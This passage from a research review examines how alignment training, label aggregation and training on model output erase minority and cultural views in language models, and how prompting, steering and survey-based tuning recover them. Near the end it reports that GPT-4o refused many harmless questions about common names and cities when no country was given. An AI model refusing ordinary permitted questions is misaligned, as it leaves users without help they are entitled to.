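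The researchers also recorded only each model's most likely answer. Even a model that had learned the exact proportions for every group would then give one answer per group, so the low diversity doesn't prove that minority answers have lost their probability. The human figure of 37.9 also includes differences between individuals that no such description could predict. But the original models, tested the same way, varied their answers more from person to person, so fine-tuning evidently made the descriptions matter less.

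The training set may be part of the reason. It has 24,324 examples, but they come from only 20 respondents per country, with each question in three wordings. If 5 percent of a country holds a view, a random sample of 20 people has a 36 percent chance of including none of them. The researchers selected respondents with varied answers, which helps, but 20 people are too few for a model to learn which kinds of Nigerians or Bolivians hold an unusual view.

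The paper also warns that fine-tuning harms minorities within a country, citing the Nigerian group whose answers the models matched worst. Alignment for that group fell from 51.5 to 37.6 in Qwen2.5, but with the full training set it rose in three of the six models. It fell in all six only when the researchers left out the American and Australian respondents.

### The low-rank explanation

According to *Aligned but Flattened*, diversity falls because fine-tuning can use only a narrow part of the model's representational space, where dominant values crowd out marginal ones. To test this, the researchers recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question and pooled them. In most cases, less than 10 percent of the original pool remained after fine-tuning. In most models, the newly active neurons numbered less than half the original pool.

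Rank counts independent directions, so the number of active neurons does not measure it. Ten neurons that always rise and fall together have a lower rank than two that vary independently. The smaller pool could also result from the flattening, since a model that is about to give everyone the same answer has less to compute. The paper describes this analysis as an interpretation, not a causal test.

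*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured effective rank more directly, in checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. SFT and DPO raised it, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered it. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always compress a model's representations, although cultural data might have a different effect. A simpler explanation for the survey results is that age, sex and education predict a person's opinions poorly, so a model trained to predict individuals' answers learns to give a typical answer.

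### Keeping annotators' disagreement

Developers can also lose minority judgments before training starts, when they combine several annotators' ratings into one label. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed in 85 percent of cases.

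The researchers then tuned seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, which they combined in five ways. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the tuned models' output.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

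Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues infer that disagreement among raters contains useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

The amount of data also differed. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings of 1,761 replies, while requiring full agreement leaves about 260 replies. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because averaging gives one label per reply and still did nearly as well as keeping every rating. But averaging doesn't preserve minority judgments. If one person gives a reply a 1 and another a 5, the average is 3, which neither chose. These results show that majority voting discards information about how toxic a reply is, but the researchers didn't measure whether a model tuned on every rating expresses more minority views.

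The choice of annotators had a smaller effect. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's, and models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives'.

### Training on the output of other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, either deliberately or because the web contains so much of it. Repeating this can cause *model collapse*, in which each generation loses more of the rare content in the original data.

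Minority views can disappear in two ways. The first is chance. If 1 percent of people hold a view and a model writes 100 answers in the right proportions, there is a 37 percent chance that none expresses it. If that happens, a model trained only on those answers has no example of the view. The second is a bias toward likely answers. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes common answers more common. At a temperature of 0.7, a 30 percent minority answer appears 23 percent of the time. If each new model learns these proportions exactly and generates data for the next at the same temperature, the share falls to 15 percent in the second round and 0.6 percent in the fifth.

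Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran an experiment of this kind with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies and trained it on those, and did this for five rounds. At each round they tested how well it identified the professions of men and women in real biographies.

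When the model completed the openings of real biographies, the gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 42 percent. By the fifth round the gap was 19.4 and the test score had fallen to 32 percent. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 and then returned to 13.5. A separate measure of stereotyping showed no steady trend with either method. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before a model's general performance visibly declines, and the first-round results support this. However, they measured stereotypes about gender and work and did not test whether the model lost anyone's views.

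A model's preferences can also spread to other models through unrelated text. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the output of models with known political or religious leanings. The training data contained no explicit opinion questions, but the smaller models acquired the same leanings. A default that one developer's SFT data created could spread this way to models whose developers never saw that data.

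The claim that minority communities suffer most from model collapse still rests mainly on argument. In *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that these communities will suffer most because their languages and views are already rare in the data and new human text is expensive to collect. They also suggest that cheap generated text could make up a larger share of the material in small languages than in large ones. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) makes a similar point about dialects, whose distinctive words and constructions are often rare.

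The position paper's only experiment is a small illustration with GPT-2. It adds GPT-2's own output to text collections in several languages and shows that the average text becomes easier for GPT-2 to predict. This would happen even without model collapse, since a model can usually predict its own text easily. The experiment also doesn't train a new model on the mixture. The paper acknowledges that most research on collapse uses theoretical models, controlled datasets or languages with plenty of data.

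It also gives reasons the outcome could be milder. Users usually tell a multilingual model which language to write in, so a small language doesn't have to come up by chance to appear in the output. Some studies also find that models stabilize when developers keep enough human-written text in the training data. For a small community, having enough depends on how much its members still write and whether developers' filters keep that text.

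## Whether lost positions can be brought back

Researchers can learn something about why a model never expresses a view by trying to recover it. Naming a country in the prompt recovers a good deal of knowledge about its customs, so models often encode such knowledge but don't use it by default. Values are harder to recover, and the largest gains have come from training on survey answers. Few studies check whether a recovered view is the group's own or a stereotype.

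### What a recovery can show

Interventions that supply less information are better tests of whether a model already encodes a view. Suppose a model always answers the land question with "yes". If it explains the trust when a user asks for the case against a sale, it must have encoded the view already, because the request doesn't contain it. If it explains the trust only after training on essays about ancestral land, the training may have taught it the view or only made it more likely to express a view it already encoded. A prompt that spells out the argument is the weakest test, because the model can repeat it.

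A failed attempt to bring back a view doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because the attempt may have failed for another reason. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested roughly 80 models in 13 locales, with questions about local culture and general questions, in English and in the local language. Suppose switching from English to Bengali lowers a model's score by 20 points on general questions but by only 12 on questions about Bangladesh. The smaller drop suggests that Bengali helps the model reach local knowledge, even though the model is weaker in Bengali overall. A researcher who saw only the raw scores could mistake weak Bengali for missing knowledge. The study found this kind of local-language advantage in nearly all settings.

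### Naming the country

When a user asks GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, it answers orange. When the user asks about pumpkins in Japan, it answers green, which is right for most Japanese pumpkins. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the *explicit–implicit localization gap*. They measured it in seven models with questions that offered an American answer and a local one, such as "George" and "Sergey" for a common name. For Turkey, the gap is

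$$P(\text{local}\mid\text{“I live in Turkey” + English question})-P(\text{local}\mid\text{Turkish question})$$

In the published version, Veselovsky and colleagues (2026) report gaps above 10 points in most of the models. In the earlier version, the average gap was 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 37 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the gap reached 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali.

The formula compares questions that differ in both language and context, so weak Bengali could account for part of Aya's 68 points. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because adding one local word to the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly shrank the gap in all models and languages.

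The sentence "I live in Turkey" doesn't tell a model which names are Turkish, so these gains are good evidence that the models had encoded the answers. They are weaker evidence that the models had treated Turkey as America. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50 percent. When the prompt didn't name the country, Gemma 2 9B picked the local answer 55 to 62 percent of the time for Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh. A model that treated these countries as America would have picked the American answer most of the time. Gemma picked the American answer most of the time only on questions about cities, where 43 percent of its answers were local.

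Naming the country also made longer texts more alike. The models wrote 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, and the average cosine similarity between versions rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o. Some increase is unavoidable, since stories set in one country share a setting. But a language model that compared the stories also judged the ones with a named country more stereotyped. The published version describes this as a fundamental trade-off between localization and diversity.

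### Changing hidden states

Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without changing the prompt. They computed the average difference between Gemma 2 9B's hidden states on prompts with and without a sentence like "I live in Turkey", and added that average at one layer while the model answered. The table gives the share of local answers.

| Questions | No country | Steering | Country named |
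|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| CulturalBench | 75% | 77% | 86% |
| Written by OpenAI's o1 | 56% | 61% | 79% |

Steering closed about two-thirds of the gap on cities but only a sixth on CulturalBench. A steering direction built from questions about names alone raised the share of local answers about cities from 43 to 67 percent. That direction can't have contained any information about cities, so the information must have come from the model itself.

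An average of the *other* countries' directions also helped somewhat, for example raising the figure for Turkey from 56 to 68 percent. The researchers saw a similar improvement when the options came from several countries, which suggests that such a direction does more than steer the model away from the American answer. Steered stories were nearly as varied as those without a country, and the judging model rated them less stereotyped than those with a country named.

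*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* builds its directions from sparse-autoencoder features instead. The researchers ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through each model and recorded how strongly every feature responded. They ranked the features by mutual information,

$$I(A;C)=\sum_{a,c}P(a,c)\log\frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)\,P(c)}$$

where $A$ is the feature's strength and $C$ is the country. The value is 0 if the feature reveals nothing about the country. For the highest-ranked features, they subtracted the average strength in statements about other countries from the average strength in statements about the target. If a feature for olive oil averages 4 in statements about Greece and 1 elsewhere, the difference $\delta_i$ is 3. The steering direction is the sum of the features' own directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its difference:

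$$v=\sum_i\delta_i\,d_i$$

Gemma 2 9B wrote some stories with this steering and no country in the prompt, and others with the country named in the prompt and no steering. Two language models then compared them. The steered stories won 48 percent of comparisons for cultural faithfulness and lost 24 percent. For rarity, meaning how uncommon the cultural details were, they won 53 percent and lost 17 percent. The remaining comparisons were ties. Because steering only strengthens features the model already has, most of the unusual details probably came from its training.

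These win rates may overstate how well the method works. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest steering strength at which the steered text outscored the country prompt on faithfulness, which gives steering an advantage when the two are then compared.

The results for Egypt show why a failed attempt to recover a position proves little. Steering alone won 5 comparisons for faithfulness and lost 11. Steering combined with naming Egypt in the prompt won 13 and lost 5 against naming Egypt alone. Someone who had tried only steering might have concluded that the model contained little about Egypt.

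The recovered content was not always specific to the target culture either. Steering toward Japan also made the text more similar to the model's profiles for South Korea and China. The paper interprets this as a sign that related cultures share a coherent part of the model's representation. It could also mean that some of the recovered content is generically East Asian, especially since the features these countries share refer largely to China.

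### Training on survey answers

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) give models information they may lack: how people in 20 countries answered the Integrated Values Survey. They selected 100 respondents per country to match the population by sex, age and education, and kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live. Language models then turned each respondent's answers into dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the answers and one that contradicts them. In one dilemma, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the reply that fits the respondent's answers advises against it. The dataset contains about 500,000 such pairs of replies.

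The researchers used DPO to tune a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They tested the copies on 900 new dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of managers that scores societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the error for a country is the average distance from its real scores:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\left|\hat\mu_d-\mu_d\right|$$

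Training reduced the error by 15.7 percent for Japan and 27.7 percent for India, with the other three countries in between. Telling the untuned model where the user came from reduced it by only 1.4 to 6.3 percent, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

The failure of the country's name alone can't show that the model lacked these values, because the model often did no better when the prompt listed the country's actual GLOBE scores. In those cases it had the information and failed to apply it. The researchers also trained a model on dilemmas that language models had invented for Indian characters, without any survey answers. This reduced the error by 7.0 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for a similar number of examples from PLURAL. The survey answers evidently helped, but part of the gain was possible without them.

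The tuned models also resembled one another much more than the countries do. The average distance between two countries' GLOBE profiles is 0.494, and between two tuned models it is 0.089, or 18 percent as much. This limits how much of the improvement can be specific to one country. For India, training reduced the error from 1.304 to 0.943. A model tuned for another country and 0.089 away from the Indian one would have an error of at most 1.032 for India, and so keep at least three-quarters of the gain. The models may therefore have mostly learned to move away from Llama's usual advice in a way that suits all five countries. Scoring each model against the other countries' profiles would settle this.

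Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies preserved more of the variation between countries, keeping 30 percent after two passes through the data. The dataset also preserves much of the disagreement within each country, since respondents differ from one another about as much in the generated comparisons as in the survey. But the test compares each model with a country's average, so it can't show whether the tuned models preserve that disagreement.

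### Training on whole distributions

Surveys record how many people gave each answer, so developers can train on the proportions directly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, did this with 3,229 questions from Pew surveys and 22 groups of Americans. For each question $q$ and group $g$, training minimizes

$$\sum_y p_{\text{group}}(y\mid q,g)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{group}}(y\mid q,g)}{p_{\text{model}}(y\mid q,g)}$$

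This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in preference tuning, so it heavily penalizes a model for dropping an answer. If 30 percent of a group answer "no" and the model gives "no" a probability of 1 percent, the loss is 0.78, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Pairwise calibrated rewards are also meant to preserve a population's split, but they use several models, while this method trains one.

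Suh and colleagues tuned four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On new questions, tuning reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the groups' real answers by 32 to 46 percent. In Llama 2 7B, it fell from 0.173 to 0.106. An even split across the options would score 0.178, so before tuning, this model did hardly better when given the group's name than a model with no information about anyone's opinions. A second sample of real respondents would score about 0.031, so the tuned model still has plenty of room for improvement.

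The gains carried over to a survey by a different organization and to groups that were not in the training data. For Americans aged 65 and over, the distance fell from 0.195 to 0.115, although the training data had no answers labeled by age. Either the model had already encoded something about how older people's opinions differ, or training had just made its answers more realistic for everyone.

To find out, the researchers named one group in the prompt and compared the model's answers with those of another group. Real groups differ more in their opinions when their education levels are further apart. The tuned model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education after training on only two, while the original model did not. Some of this could be interpolation between the two levels, but it is still the best evidence in these studies that training on new data can also bring out knowledge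 a model already has. However, the groups are all large, such as older Americans, and the same training may not work for a group as small as the people of a few villages.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the answers of the US public as a whole. The distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on new questions. But raising the temperature by the same amount for every question was enough to reduce it to 0.17. A higher temperature spreads a model's probability more evenly across the possible answers without changing their ranking, so more than half of the gain did not require teaching the model anything about particular opinions.

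Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Nearly every combination improved. Some of the largest gains came from training on COVID or politics and testing on trust in institutions. Training on one topic probably helps with related ones, but a general increase in spread would also improve results on all of them.

Training had little visible effect outside the multiple-choice format. Jo asked the original and tuned models to write about topics including the death penalty and universal healthcare, sampled 100 responses to each question, and found no discernible difference. The comparison was informal, but it suggests that a model can learn to choose the answer letters that match survey responses without changing the opinions it writes. The tuned model also became less accurate on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

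### Whether the group would recognize the answer

Most of these results come from automated scoring, and few of the studies checked for disagreement within a group.

| Study | Intervention | Who or what judged the result | Disagreement within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Country named, or steering | Answer key, language model | Not tested |
| *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* | Cultural features amplified | Two language models | Not tested |
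| Agarwal and colleagues | DPO on survey-based dilemmas | Language model, 176 people | Preserved in the data, not tested in the models |
| Suh and colleagues | Training on group distributions | Survey answers | Partly recovered for large US groups |
| Jo | Training on national distributions | Survey answers | Partly recovered for the US public |

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 176 evaluators online from India, Brazil and Japan. The evaluators preferred the tuned model's answers to those of the original model 72 percent of the time in India and 71 percent in Japan. In Brazil they did so 58 percent of the time, which was not significantly above chance.

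The evaluators chose the answer that was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. For the land question, someone who believes the land is a trust but knows that most people would sell should pick "yes". A model that had lost the minority view would do well on this test, as would one that repeated a popular stereotype. The evaluators also marked the answer that fitted their own values, but the analysis leaves those choices out because the sample was too small and unrepresentative to estimate a country's values. One evaluator in Japan wrote that Japanese society emphasizes harmony, while they themselves cared more about individual expression.

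In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about their own values and the values they thought their community expected. Language models playing members of these communities usually matched the perceived expectations better than people's own values. The models also varied less between demographic groups than real people did. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller ones, such as Eurasians. Yao and colleagues warn that perceived expectations can favor highly visible norms, reproduce stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people value.

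They also give a reason to doubt PLURAL's step of inferring the advice a person would want from that person's survey answers. In their data, a participant's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values the participant would put first in a concrete situation only 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A language model had to translate the participants' stated priorities into the questionnaire's categories, which may have made the relationship look weaker than it is. But people's priorities also changed with the topic, with conformity ranking above self-direction on questions of law and below it on personal life choices.

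Recovering a group's verdict doesn't guarantee recovering its reasons either. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation. The one from Singapore cared about accuracy, and the one from China cared about public safety and social order. A model might likewise learn that a group opposes selling inherited land, but explain that all the heirs should agree first when the group has a different reason.

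Members of a community can catch errors that automated scoring misses. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities judged illustrated stories that seven language models had written about characters from those communities living with diabetes. Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa participants all found sadza, a Zimbabwean maize porridge, in stories about their own people. Kenyans eat a similar porridge called ugali, so the substitution resembles absorption, though Zimbabwean food is hardly dominant. A dominant culture's influence was clearer in Mozambique, where a participant noticed that the Portuguese used the gerund in the Brazilian way.

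Some details were specific but wrong. One story described *umxhentso*, an AmaXhosa dance, as a food. A judge who doesn't know the word could easily credit the story with a rare cultural detail. Other stories contained no obvious mistake but could have been about anyone.

Five language models scored the same stories. Their scores correlated closely with those of Luo participants (0.82 to 0.89), but not reliably with those of AmaXhosa participants. The Xichangana participants from Mozambique gave their stories an average of 24.5 out of 100, and the models rated those stories 35 to 45 points higher. The steering results are therefore hard to trust for small communities, because they rely entirely on language models to judge the stories. The 19 participants can't represent everyone in their communities. The Xichangana participants often disagreed about individual stories, but they agreed that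 the stories were poor overall.

### Views that appear only on request

Even if a model can fully recover a view on request, users who don't ask won't see it. Someone who has never heard that land can be a trust won't know to ask for that argument, and someone who holds the view has to explain where they come from before the model takes it into account. Veselovsky and colleagues argue that prompts that don't name a country are closer to how people really use chatbots, while prompts that name one mainly measure what a model is capable of.

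The usual reply is that a model has to default to something. Declining to answer is rarely a good alternative. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o refused 64 percent of the questions about cities and 32 percent of those about names. Refusing is reasonable when a user asks for a common name "here", but it would be tiresome for every question on which cultures differ. Guessing the culture from the language works badly for Portuguese, as the Mozambican stories show, and worse for English. Agarwal and colleagues point out that defaulting to the typical values of a user's country risks stereotyping the user, while ignoring national differences flattens them.

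This reply justifies having a default, but not giving the same answer every time or relying on the minority to prompt for their own views. If a short prompt can bring a view back, developers can include that prompt themselves. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, asking for diverse values, without naming any, made traditional replies much more common. On the land question, the model could add a sentence saying that about three in ten people regard the land as a trust. It would need to have the proportion right, and training on survey distributions might help with that.

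Developers may also decide against restoring some views. PLURAL hardly changed the models' average position on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training may be the reason, since matching some countries more closely could mean endorsing unequal rights to work for men and women. A developer could keep that view out of the model's default answers and still have the model explain, when asked, who holds it and why.
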